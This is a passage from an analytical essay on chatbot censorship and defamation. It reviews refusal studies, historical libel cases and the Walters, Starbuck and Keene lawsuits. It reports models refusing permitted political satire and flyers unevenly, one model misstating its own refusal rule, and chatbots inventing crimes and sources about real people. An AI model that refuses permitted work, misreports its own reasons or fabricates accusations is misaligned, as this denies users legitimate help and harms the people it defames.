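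Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate refusals for safety from political censorship. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that governments or the platform had removed, and half were adapted to other countries from prompts on topics sensitive in China. They then replaced each prompt with a mild question about whether the model could answer questions on the same topics. They counted a refusal of this question as censorship, since it contained nothing harmful.

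GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original prompts and 7.0% of the mild ones, a drop of about four fifths. For a version of DeepSeek R1, the rate fell only from 25.8% to 11.8%. The researchers also report a censorship rate of 26.7% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but that figure excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. It refused 3.5% of all the mild prompts. The method shows that a topic alone can trigger a refusal. It cannot establish a political motive, because a model trained to be too cautious would produce the same result.

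The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports the largest test of newer models. The Board is an independent body, funded through a trust, that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies on requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

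The models refused 34% of requests for critical protest flyers or satirical limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16% respectively, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The report's figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models are less reliable because its text doesn't match one of its tables.

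Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusal to produce a flyer against Turkey's president included the claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which the Trump and Charles flyers contradict. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their refusals are unreliable, so the claim is poor evidence of any real policy.

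Speech laws cannot fully explain the differences. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, against 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board could examine only the answers, and says it cannot determine whether training text, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture caused the differences. Flyers and limericks are advocacy and satire, so a refusal to write one doesn't show that the model would conceal a documented crime.

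Training text can bias a chatbot in favour of a government even when no filter blocks anything. Fortune (2026) describes an audit in which raters compared answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In a second audit, covering 37 countries, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers attribute this to state-controlled media in the training text. A truth filter that relied on the same media would have the same bias.

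### Preventing harm and protecting the powerful

A developer may suppress an accusation to protect someone from a false claim, or to protect a government or an owner from a true one. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the rule would do if good evidence for the accusation appeared. A rule against false accusations should let the accusation through, while a rule that protects a politician would still block it. Grok's February instruction went further by discarding the evidence itself.

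This test has exceptions, because some true statements can cause harm. In the Oversight Board's study, several models refused to produce flyers on the grounds that they might put someone in danger. The Board stresses that it sent its requests from Australia, where such flyers are legal. But each flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned, so concern for a user in Thailand or Saudi Arabia had some basis, though it is a weaker reason for refusing a limerick.

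Suppose a chatbot with a tone filter declines to discuss corruption allegations against a minister. The developer may have wanted to avoid repeating a rumour, to please the minister's government, or both. It is hard for the user to tell which, because the filter doesn't take evidence into account and the refusal would be the same in each case. The developer can justify the refusal only by saying that the allegations are negative. If it filtered by truth instead, it could give a reason that outsiders can check, such as that the only source had retracted its story.

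The law can also combine the purposes. China's rules for generative AI, as Noels and colleagues summarise them, require systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and also forbid discrimination, the promotion of terrorism, and false and harmful information. If a company trained its model to follow all of these requirements, users could not tell from a refusal which one had caused it.

A tone filter that treats everyone alike still helps a politician with several convictions far more than one with a clean record, even if nobody intended to favor either.

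Outsiders can look for selective treatment by asking a chatbot about politicians from different countries whose records are equally bad. This can reveal a difference but not the motive for it. With its default filters on, Gemini refused 8.0% of requests about people born in the United States and 0.9% of those about people born in China, and nearly all the refusals about the American-born were error messages from a filter. That resembles the Russian models' reluctance to discuss Russians. It might reflect political pressure, but Google could also have been trying to avoid complaints of bias in its home market.

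## False statements that sound harmless or flattering in libel law

A tone filter can stop a damaging falsehood only if the falsehood sounds unfavourable. Courts in Scotland, England and New York have heard claims over falsehoods that sounded harmless or flattering, in a birth notice, a photo caption, a chocolate advertisement and an admiring children's biography. The first three claims were for defamation, and the fourth was under a privacy statute, which has different requirements.

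### A birth notice and an engagement caption

In August 1901 the Edinburgh newspaper The Scotsman announced that George Morrison's wife had given birth to twin sons at the Caledonian Hotel in Ullapool, which he managed. There were no twins, and the couple had married only that July. A stranger would have read the notice as happy family news, but to anyone who knew the wedding date it implied that the Morrisons had slept together long before they married, which was a disgrace at the time.

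The Morrisons claimed £1,000. According to Evening Star's *The Twins That Were Not* (1902), written before the judgment, The Scotsman argued that it required a name and address with every notice, that the sender had given both, and that its staff saw nothing suspicious in the text. The judges in *Morrison v Ritchie* (1902) nevertheless held that the couple had a valid claim. The newspaper's good faith was no defence because the law usually presumes malice if a statement is false and defamatory, as the Scottish Law Commission, which advises on law reform, explained in a 2016 discussion paper that cited the case.

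*Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929) concerned an engagement notice that did not mention the woman it harmed. The Daily Mirror printed a photograph of a racehorse owner, known as Mr Corrigan, with a woman at the races, and added that their engagement "has been announced". Corrigan's real name was Cassidy, and he already had a wife, Mildred. Readers who knew her could infer that she had been living with him unmarried. She won £500, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award by two judges to one, according to *Peculiar Libel Appeal*, a newspaper report of the ruling.

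The Daily Mirror's source was Corrigan himself, who had told the photographer that he was engaged and had agreed to an announcement. He was not very reliable, since he also claimed to be a general in the Mexican army, as Quimbee's *Cassidy v. Daily Mirror Newspapers, Ltd* mentions. Lord Justice Greer, dissenting, thought that the newspaper could not be expected to know about the marriage. For the majority this did not matter, because liability depends "on the fact of defamation" (quoted in the case summary *Cassidy v Daily Mirror*) and not on what the publisher intended.

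### The golfer in the chocolate advertisement

In June 1928 the chocolate maker J S Fry and Sons published a caricature of Cyril Tolley, a leading amateur golfer, in two national newspapers. It showed a packet of Fry's chocolate sticking out of his pocket. In a limerick underneath, his caddie admired his shot and compared it to the chocolate. Fry had not asked Tolley's permission or paid him.

The advertisement in *Tolley v J S Fry* was harmful because of the rules of amateur sport. At the trial, the secretary of two golf clubs said that any reputable club would probably ask an amateur to resign if he had let himself be used in advertising. When the House of Lords decided the case in 1931, Lord Dunedin asked whether a reader could reasonably infer that Tolley had agreed to appear in the advertisement and, if so, whether that would damage his position as an amateur. Four of the five judges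 held that the trial judge had been right to leave the case to the jury, which had found for Tolley. They ordered a new trial only on the amount of damages, because the Court of Appeal had found the jury's award of £1,000 excessive.

Lord Tomlin said the drawing was "admittedly innocent" if regarded in vacuo, meaning apart from its circumstances. Fry's barrister seems to have regarded it this way. When the company asked before the campaign whether each proposed caricature was libellous, the barrister rejected several but passed Tolley's as not defamatory in itself. Yet in the month the advertisement appeared, Fry's advertising agents warned the company against using two amateur tennis players, because amateurs had to guard their status. The agents also mentioned that Tolley might have a quarrel with Fry. So the company had the information it needed to foresee the harm, which a check of the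 drawing alone could not reveal.

Lord Blanesburgh dissented. He thought the caricature so vulgar that nobody who knew of Tolley could suppose he had agreed to it. He also found it odd that the drawing could defame a golfer when, as the parties seemed to accept, a similar drawing of a statesman would have been harmless. But a statesman had no amateur status to lose, so the inference that he had agreed to the drawing would have done him much less damage.

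### The admiring biography of Warren Spahn

Warren Spahn was one of the great pitchers in American baseball. Milton Shapiro wrote *The Warren Spahn Story* for young readers, and Julian Messner published it without Spahn's consent. Shapiro wrote that Spahn had received a Bronze Star, a military decoration, and had "raced out into the teeth of the enemy barrage" in the Second World War. He also wrote that Spahn surprised his fiancée at her front door when he returned from Europe. The trial judge, Markowitz, found all of this untrue. Spahn had no Bronze Star, and his fiancée had met him at the station after he telephoned.

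The praise was harmful because Spahn and those close to him knew the real story. Markowitz called the invented heroics embarrassing and found that the book had caused Spahn "humiliation and mental anguish". He awarded Spahn $10,000 and banned further publication.

Spahn sued under Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which prohibit using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The courts had made exceptions for news and factual biography, and Spahn argued that a largely invented biography fell outside them. Because he was not suing for defamation, he did not have to prove that anyone thought less of him.

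The publisher appealed. Breitel (1965), in *Spahn v Julian Messner Inc*, upheld the judgment and called the book's flattering tone "immaterial", except perhaps to the amount of damages. He wrote that undeserved praise may make a person look more ridiculous than the facts would, at least to readers who know enough of the truth. The person may also strongly object to an exaggerated portrayal. He added that it can be hard to tell what counts as flattering. Breitel himself called the book laudatory, but Markowitz had found passages that portrayed Spahn as frantic, too interested in his own career and "obviously on the verge of a breakdown". A classifier that gave the whole book one score for tone would probably have missed them.

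New York's highest court also upheld the judgment, but the US Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of a recent ruling on free speech. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc*, Keating (1967) reached the same result under a stricter rule, which now required a public figure to show that the account was substantially false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Shapiro had admitted inventing dialogue and incidents. He had also kept the Bronze Star in the book after the Army told him that Spahn had not earned it, though the Army added that its records might be wrong.

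Two judges dissented. They would have allowed fiction about a willing public figure unless it was shown to hurt him or designed to do so. A New York appeals court was still following the majority's rule in 2017, according to the New York Appellate Digest. The rule protects a public figure against flattering falsehoods only when the invention is pervasive and knowing, so an honest mistake in a factual biography would not be enough.

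### Innuendo and the limits of scoring a sentence

In defamation law, an innuendo is a harmful meaning that words acquire from their circumstances, whether or not the writer intended it. *Grubb v Bristol United Press Ltd* records an English judge's 1963 description of it as a meaning created by "a conjunction of the words with something outside them". The outside fact was a wedding date in the Morrisons' case, a marriage in Mildred Cassidy's and amateur status in Tolley's. A court learns of such facts because the person who sues has to set them out, but no one does this for a filter that checks an answer before anyone has complained.

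Suppose the court that convicted Ines Hallworth of forgery also barred her from inspecting buildings. A chatbot then falsely states that she inspected a block of flats in March 2020. Readers who know about the ban will conclude that she defied it. The same false sentence about an inspector without a ban would harm nobody. The two sentences differ only in the name, so a program that scores the sentence alone has no basis for treating them differently. If it blocked both, it would have to block most statements about people's work.

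This also limits how well a filter can estimate seriousness. Unlike the wording of a bribery accusation, the wording of a birth notice is not a good guide to the damage the statement would do. A language model's training is unlikely to supply the missing information about someone as obscure as a hotel manager in Ullapool.

A truth filter has an advantage here because it can reject a false claim without working out why the claim would hurt. It could have stopped the birth notice because there was no record of the twins, and the Bronze Star claim because of the Army's reply. The engagement caption would have been harder to catch, since a filter that accepted Corrigan's own word would have found support for it, and only a search of the marriage records would have exposed the problem. Fry's advertisement might have passed even a thorough check because it never stated that Tolley had agreed to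 appear. To catch it, a filter would have to check what readers would infer as well as what the text states.

The invented quotation from Reuben Binns raises a similar problem, since any damage would come from where it appeared rather than from its words. Binns and Edwards point out that English courts have been willing to assume that a reasonable reader can infer what a text implies. But this case would be easier for a truth filter than Tolley's, because someone can ask Binns whether he said it.

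### How strictly neutral claims need checking

One objection is that such cases are rare and most false neutral claims hurt nobody. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for someone's graduation, usually nothing happens. Checking every such detail as carefully as a criminal accusation would make a chatbot slower and more expensive for little benefit.

Defamation law supports much of this objection, because a defamatory statement must damage someone's reputation as well as be false. The Scottish Law Commission notes that a 2013 Act for England and Wales goes further and requires proof of serious harm.

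In 1926 the Court of Appeal rejected a libel claim by Major Charles Emerson, a fish auctioneer in Grimsby. *Hadn't Been Wed* reports that a local newspaper had described his wedding a day early and said the couple were on honeymoon in the south of England. When he turned up at the fish market, his colleagues ridiculed him. His lawyer suggested people might say he had soon tired of his bride. One judge would have preferred to leave the question to a jury, but the court ruled against Emerson without needing to hear the newspaper's lawyer.

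Even a false statement about a court order may not be libellous. *Russell v Stubbs Ltd* summarises a 1913 case in which a published list wrongly named a man as having lost a claim for money. He argued that readers would think he couldn't pay his debts, but the House of Lords held that the entry did not carry that meaning.

What damages a reputation also changes over time. Few people in Britain today would think less of a couple for having children soon after their wedding, so the notice about the Morrisons would probably not be defamatory now. Other statements that sound harmless still lead to libel claims. In 2009 a newspaper reported that Elena Baturina, the wife of Moscow's mayor, had bought a London mansion for £50 million, which she denied. Press Gazette's *Court of Appeal allows Times innuendo claim to continue* (2011) explains that Russian law required public officials to declare their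 assets, so a reader who knew this might conclude that she had hidden an asset. The court allowed her claim to proceed but did not decide whether she should win. It also refused to abandon the rule from Cassidy that a publisher can be liable for a meaning it could not have foreseen, according to 5RB's *Elena Baturina’s appeal succeeds, Sunday Times’ cross-appeal allowed in part*.

Court cases are a poor measure of how often neutral falsehoods do harm, because suing is expensive and many people never learn what a chatbot has told others about them. Even a very low rate of harm could matter for a widely used system. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot makes a million claims about people, 60,000 of them are false but sound neutral or flattering, and one in a thousand of those does real damage. A tone filter would let those 60 damaging claims through.

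It seems reasonable to check most neutral claims lightly and spend more effort on the kinds that caused trouble in these cases. Claims about marriages, births, property, military honours and commercial endorsements can affect how people judge someone, and a developer can often check them against a record or with the person concerned. A graduation year usually needs less checking. Data protection law may still require correcting a harmless error, such as a wrong birthday, but that duty is separate from preventing damage to reputation.

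No advance check can anticipate every innuendo, so developers also need to take complaints about neutral statements seriously. The person described often knows the outside fact that a filter lacks, and may want little more than a correction. In March 1929 Tolley's solicitors offered to halt his case if Fry paid his costs and published a statement that he had not known about the advertisement, agreed to it or received any money, but Fry was willing to say only that it had not paid him.

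## American libel law applied to chatbots in Walters and Starbuck

Mildred Cassidy won £500 even though the Daily Mirror had believed what her husband told its photographer. In the United States today, she would also have to prove that the newspaper was at fault, which the Supreme Court requires of people who sue the press for libel. This requirement matters a lot when the publisher is an AI company, because normally nobody reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

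Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks libel suits over chatbot output on his blog, had counted nine in American courts by the summer of 2026, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. The radio host Mark Walters lost his suit against OpenAI in 2025. In 2026, judges let the activist Robby Starbuck and the author Jimmy Keene proceed with their suits against Google, without deciding whether either man's allegations are true.

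### What someone who sues has to prove

State law sets the basic elements of defamation. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five for Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, it must be published (received by someone other than the plaintiff), it must refer to the plaintiff, the recipient must understand its defamatory character, and the plaintiff must suffer injury. One recipient is enough for publication, so a chatbot's answer to a single user may qualify. The Supreme Court has added requirements about falsity and fault to protect freedom of speech.

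Under the older common law, courts presumed that a defamatory statement was false and left the publisher to prove it true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court reversed this for private people who sue a newspaper over a matter of public concern. Maurice Hepps had sued over articles linking him to organised crime, and the Court held that he had to prove them false. It accepted that some plaintiffs would lose because nobody could establish the truth either way. The Court left open whether the rule covers defendants outside the media, and it is unclear whether an AI company counts as media.

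A truth filter treats missing evidence in the opposite way from the Hepps rule. If no record showed whether Ines Hallworth had taken bribes, she would lose a case under Hepps, but the filter would suppress the accusation. The Court had good reason for its rule, since a mistaken judgment punishes a speaker and may frighten others into silence. A developer that withholds an unsupported accusation doesn't punish anyone, although its users may miss something true. So the developer need not copy the law's burden of proof. Meta in effect copied it by limiting its definition of defamation to "verifiably false" statements.

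A claim can also be slightly wrong without being false in law. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a magazine profile containing quotations he said he had never uttered. The Supreme Court said that minor inaccuracies don't matter if the substance of a statement is true. The error has to change the statement's effect on the reader. Similarly, knowingly altering someone's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning. A chatbot that dated Hallworth's forgery conviction to 2018 instead of 2019 would be safe under this rule. If it reported a bribery conviction instead, a court would have to decide whether readers would think significantly worse of her for bribery than for forgery.

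In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions as a class from libel law. A newspaper column had implied that Michael Milkovich, a school wrestling coach in Ohio, lied under oath, and the newspaper defended this as opinion. The Court asked whether the column implied something that evidence could prove false, and whether readers could reasonably take it as stating actual facts. Under this test, "Hallworth is a crook" may be defamatory if readers take it as a report of crimes, even with "in my opinion" added.

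Fault is usually the hardest thing to prove. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The case arose from a full-page advertisement for the civil rights movement that got several details wrong, including how often police had arrested Martin Luther King. The Court overturned an Alabama jury's $500,000 award to a city commissioner. It later extended the rule to public figures and explained that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, not just carelessness. Adams notes that the plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

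Despite its name, actual malice does not mean hostility. A writer can attack someone viciously without actual malice, and Warren Spahn proved much the same kind of fault in his lawsuit over an admiring children's book about him.

Private people have less to prove. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) concerned a Chicago lawyer whom a far-right magazine had falsely called a communist. The Supreme Court let each state choose a standard for private plaintiffs as long as it required some fault, and most states chose *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. On matters of public concern, private plaintiffs who prove only negligence can recover money for actual injury, but not damages that courts presume or award as punishment. The Court also described what lawyers now call a limited-purpose public figure, someone who joins a particular public controversy and has to prove actual malice for statements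 about that controversy.

A libel claim requires a defamatory statement, so the statement must have an unfavourable meaning, which even a cheerful birth notice can carry. That meaning is never enough by itself. Hallworth would lose a suit over the true report of her forgery conviction, and even over the false bribery claim she would have to prove that the publisher was at fault.

### Walters v. OpenAI

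In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT warned him it could not access the document. After further queries, it said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. According to Walters's court brief, available from Law360 (2025), Alan Gottlieb was the one suing Walters in the invented story. Walters had no part in the real lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

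Riehl had a copy of the real complaint. According to ABA Journal, he established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and did not explain why, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Tedone (2026) stresses in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the judge's three grounds were independent.

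The first ground was that the answer did not communicate a defamatory meaning. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating actual facts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel picks out four facts behind this conclusion: ChatGPT's warning about the document, the statement in OpenAI's terms of use that answers may be inaccurate, Riehl's copy of the complaint, and how quickly he recognised the invention. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. Separately, Cason found that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

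This ground depends heavily on who was reading. An accusation of embezzlement is damaging, and a user who knew less than Riehl might have believed it. The disclaimers apply to everything ChatGPT produces, so they couldn't help him tell this false answer from a true one. He discovered the error by checking the source, as a truth filter would.

The second ground was fault. Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability, under which OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short, and he offered none.

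Cason also classified Walters, whose radio programme had 1.2 million listeners per quarter-hour, as a public figure, at least on this subject. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. Walters did not challenge this testimony, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer to Riehl would probably be false.

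The third ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that the accusation had not harmed him. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Some courts presume damages for accusations of crime, but his admission rebutted any presumption, and he would also have had to prove actual malice because the accusation involved a matter of public concern.

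One trial court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Walters had an unusually weak case. Haynes Boone, another law firm, lists questions the ruling leaves open, including what happens when many people receive a false answer, when they believe it, when it causes measurable loss, or when the person it describes has already told the company that it is false. Most of these questions arise in the later suits against Google.

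### Starbuck v. Google: the allegations

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's claim that he was at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The parties settled that August, and in October he sued Google in Delaware. The following account comes from his complaint, as Adams summarises it, and no court has tested it.

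In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and, when asked, would argue for his execution. He posted about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, and Starbuck posted again. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

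The suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine involve sexual assault, abuse or misconduct, and four place Starbuck at the Capitol riot. According to others, he was convicted of violating a restraining order, abused an ex-wife (he has no ex-wife), and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as being about Bard, but all 22 statements date from after Bard's merger with Gemini.

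A good tone filter would have blocked all 22. This is weak evidence for filtering by tone, however, because people sue over false claims that damage them. Nobody sues for libel over an accurate report that a chatbot withheld, so court cases don't show how often a tone filter would block true claims.

### Why the judge let Starbuck's case continue

On 24 July 2026 Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. The case can proceed if success is possible, which is a lower standard than federal courts apply. Adams wrote that she intended "no agreement with the truth" of what Starbuck alleged. Google assumed for this motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so she did not have to decide that either.

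Google's first main argument was that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not identified who received the statements. Starbuck pointed to his children and colleagues, and to two people who had approached him about accusations they had read. He also relied on an answer from Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he wanted the court to distrust its AI on everything except this number. Adams replied that rejecting the number would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour. She thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users, had counted correctly, and had not been manipulated into its answer.

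The number is very weak evidence. A chatbot normally has no access to records of other people's conversations, so the number is probably another hallucination. A truth filter would suppress it for lack of support, however precise it looks. But Starbuck may not need the number if he can find the two people who approached him. His lawyer acknowledged in court that they would probably have to testify.

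Google also relied on Walters. Adams answered that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement, and that Cason had ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew. Starbuck's complaint did not include Google's disclaimers, so Adams could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them, and she left the question of their effect for later.

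The other main argument was about actual malice, since both sides accepted for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Adams noted that circumstantial evidence can help prove this, such as an invented story, a motive to defame, or a refusal to acknowledge or retract a known error.

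Starbuck also cited an answer in which Google's AI described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google said that he must have manipulated the system into producing it. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that the AI could examine its own design and had reported it accurately, "sensational as that theory may be". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the same theory.

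Volokh had dismissed this kind of evidence when Starbuck filed the suit, calling the AI's supposed admissions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) because a system's output about facts or law does not show what the facts or the law are. This seems right, since the answer about bias is a claim about real people, Google's executives, and needs as much support as any accusation against Starbuck does. Accepting it because a chatbot produced it would repeat the mistake Starbuck is suing over.

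The notices are much better evidence. Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed what the 2025 letters contained, and that they had gone to lawyers rather than the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. She was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI's output, since managing such a system is a team effort. She also gave the posts about Bard some weight, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a defect.

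On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of injury. Adams found that Starbuck's alleged fear of attacks on himself and his family, amid death threats, was enough at this stage under either state's law.

The letters raise a problem that Adams did not have to resolve. A newspaper that receives a complaint knows which article to correct, but a chatbot may invent a new accusation each time. If the letters in summer 2025 complained about sexual assault allegations, they may not show that Google knew an October statement about a shooting was false. Google could argue, as OpenAI did in Walters, that it knew only that its system makes mistakes. Starbuck could answer that repeated inventions about one man are a far more specific warning than a general error rate. For a developer deciding how to run its system, Starbuck's answer is stronger. If nearly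 every accusation a model has made about someone has turned out to be false, the model should not make another without checking it.

### Keene v. Google

Jimmy Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, made four false statements about him in May and June 2025: that he was sentenced to life without parole for "multiple convictions", that he was sentenced to life for murdering three women, that he was convicted of drug trafficking, and that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Hall received a life sentence, so Google's system may have confused the two men.

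Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. A program that compared each summary with the cited page could therefore have stopped it without wider research. Keene says he complained three times, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI.

Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago ruled on 14 September 2026 that Keene could proceed over three of the four summaries, but not the one about drug trafficking, which was close to the crime Keene had admitted. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Google said that a disclaimer warns users of possible mistakes, but Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed none, and Durkin left that factual dispute for later. He also did not accept that a link to a correct source cures a false summary. Many ordinary users have no reason to follow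 the link, and a citation suggests that the summary already reports what the source says.

Durkin distinguished Walters because it involved a different kind of product. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, knew its weaknesses and received several warnings, whereas someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts. If other courts follow this reasoning, the same false sentence could be defamatory at the top of a search page but not in a chatbot's reply. The distinction may become harder to apply as people use chatbots for ordinary searches.

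Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the new complaint adds four statements from June to September 2026. One repeats the life sentence in Butner, about a year after Google's apologies. Another gives him ten years in prison from 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". The ten years are right, but the start year is wrong, and Keene says he never faced a weapons charge. Under the Masson rule, the wrong year would hardly matter, but an invented weapons charge might. A filter that could only pass or block the whole statement would have to either let the weapons charge through or remove the accurate prison term with it. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene also has to prove actual malice, and he relies mainly on Google's failure to correct its system over 17 months.

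A company's lawsuit may clarify more about damages. Wolf River Electric, a solar firm in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it seeks more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts.

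### The debate on libel by chatbot

Volokh argues that existing law can deal with these cases. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion recorded a week after the Starbuck ruling, he explains why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. This federal law shields online services from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot's developer supplies the system that writes the words. He also thinks that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error, since people often act on a rumour they know may be false. He supports this by quoting a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users learn to trust the models.

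Volokh puts most weight on notice when assessing fault. Starbuck alleges that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers knew about them. Volokh thinks this might be enough to show actual malice if Starbuck can prove it and if the readers might have been deceived.

Others doubt that libel law will offer much of a remedy. Before Cason ruled, an article from the think tank AEI warned that if OpenAI's arguments succeeded, suing an AI company for defamation might become "a fool's errand", especially for public figures. The companies would then not have to pay for the damage to people's reputations. Goldman, a law professor who thought that Walters should never have sued, wrote after the ruling that such lawsuits are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. He added that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which a court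 would judge its care.

In the two 2026 rulings, neither judge would dismiss a case because of Google's disclaimers, which weakens the prediction that disclaimers will end these suits early but does not refute it. Google can still produce its disclaimers as evidence, and both plaintiffs still have to prove what particular people at Google knew.

### What a developer can and cannot take from libel law

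The fault requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot because it concerns a person's state of mind. A court can ask what a reporter knew when he invented a criminal conviction, but when a model invents one, usually no employee has seen the sentence, and the law has no settled way to treat the model's internal signals as knowledge. A public figure may have almost no chance of winning a suit over a first false answer, even a very damaging one. Notifying the company of the error helps the plaintiff because people there can then know about it.

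Libel law also works slowly and only after publication. Walters waited almost two years for a ruling on one answer. A filter has perhaps a few seconds to decide, without lawyers on both sides gathering evidence. Courts can accept a demanding and expensive procedure because they hear few cases, but a developer needs a rule for millions of answers.

A developer can avoid liability for a false answer while its model continues to misinform people. It might win because a reader was sceptical, because the victim could not prove a loss, or because its error rate was no worse than its competitors'. AEI sees a benefit in the Walters ruling because it encourages companies to disclose their products' defects, but a general warning leaves the user to find out which claims are wrong.

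Libel law gives developers an incentive to filter by tone, even though its tests do not favour doing so. A builder who hires Hallworth because a chatbot left out her forgery conviction has no libel claim against the developer, and neither does anyone misled by her invented doctorate. Cason's rejection of strict liability reduces the pressure towards purely positive answers that Henderson and colleagues expected, but a cautious company may still prefer silence to paying to defend its chatbot's accuracy in court.

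A developer can learn more from the questions courts ask in libel cases than from the rules about who pays. Courts ask whether a damaging statement is false before they hold anyone responsible for it. They ask what care the publisher took, which for a chatbot could mean comparing a summary with the page it cites. They also look at what the publisher did after somebody reported an error, and a developer that ignores such reports loses its best excuse.

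However, a complaint does not prove that a claim is false, because people also object to accurate reports. A developer that deleted everything people complained about would make it easy for politicians to hide bad records. If Hallworth objected to reports that she was convicted of bribery and forgery, the developer should check the court register, remove the false report of bribery and keep the accurate report of forgery.

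## The Munich judgment on Google's AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries that wrongly said Jimmy Keene had received a life sentence, also linked two German publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The court examined ten statements individually, asking whether each was fact or opinion, what evidence supported it and, in some cases, which side had to supply that evidence.

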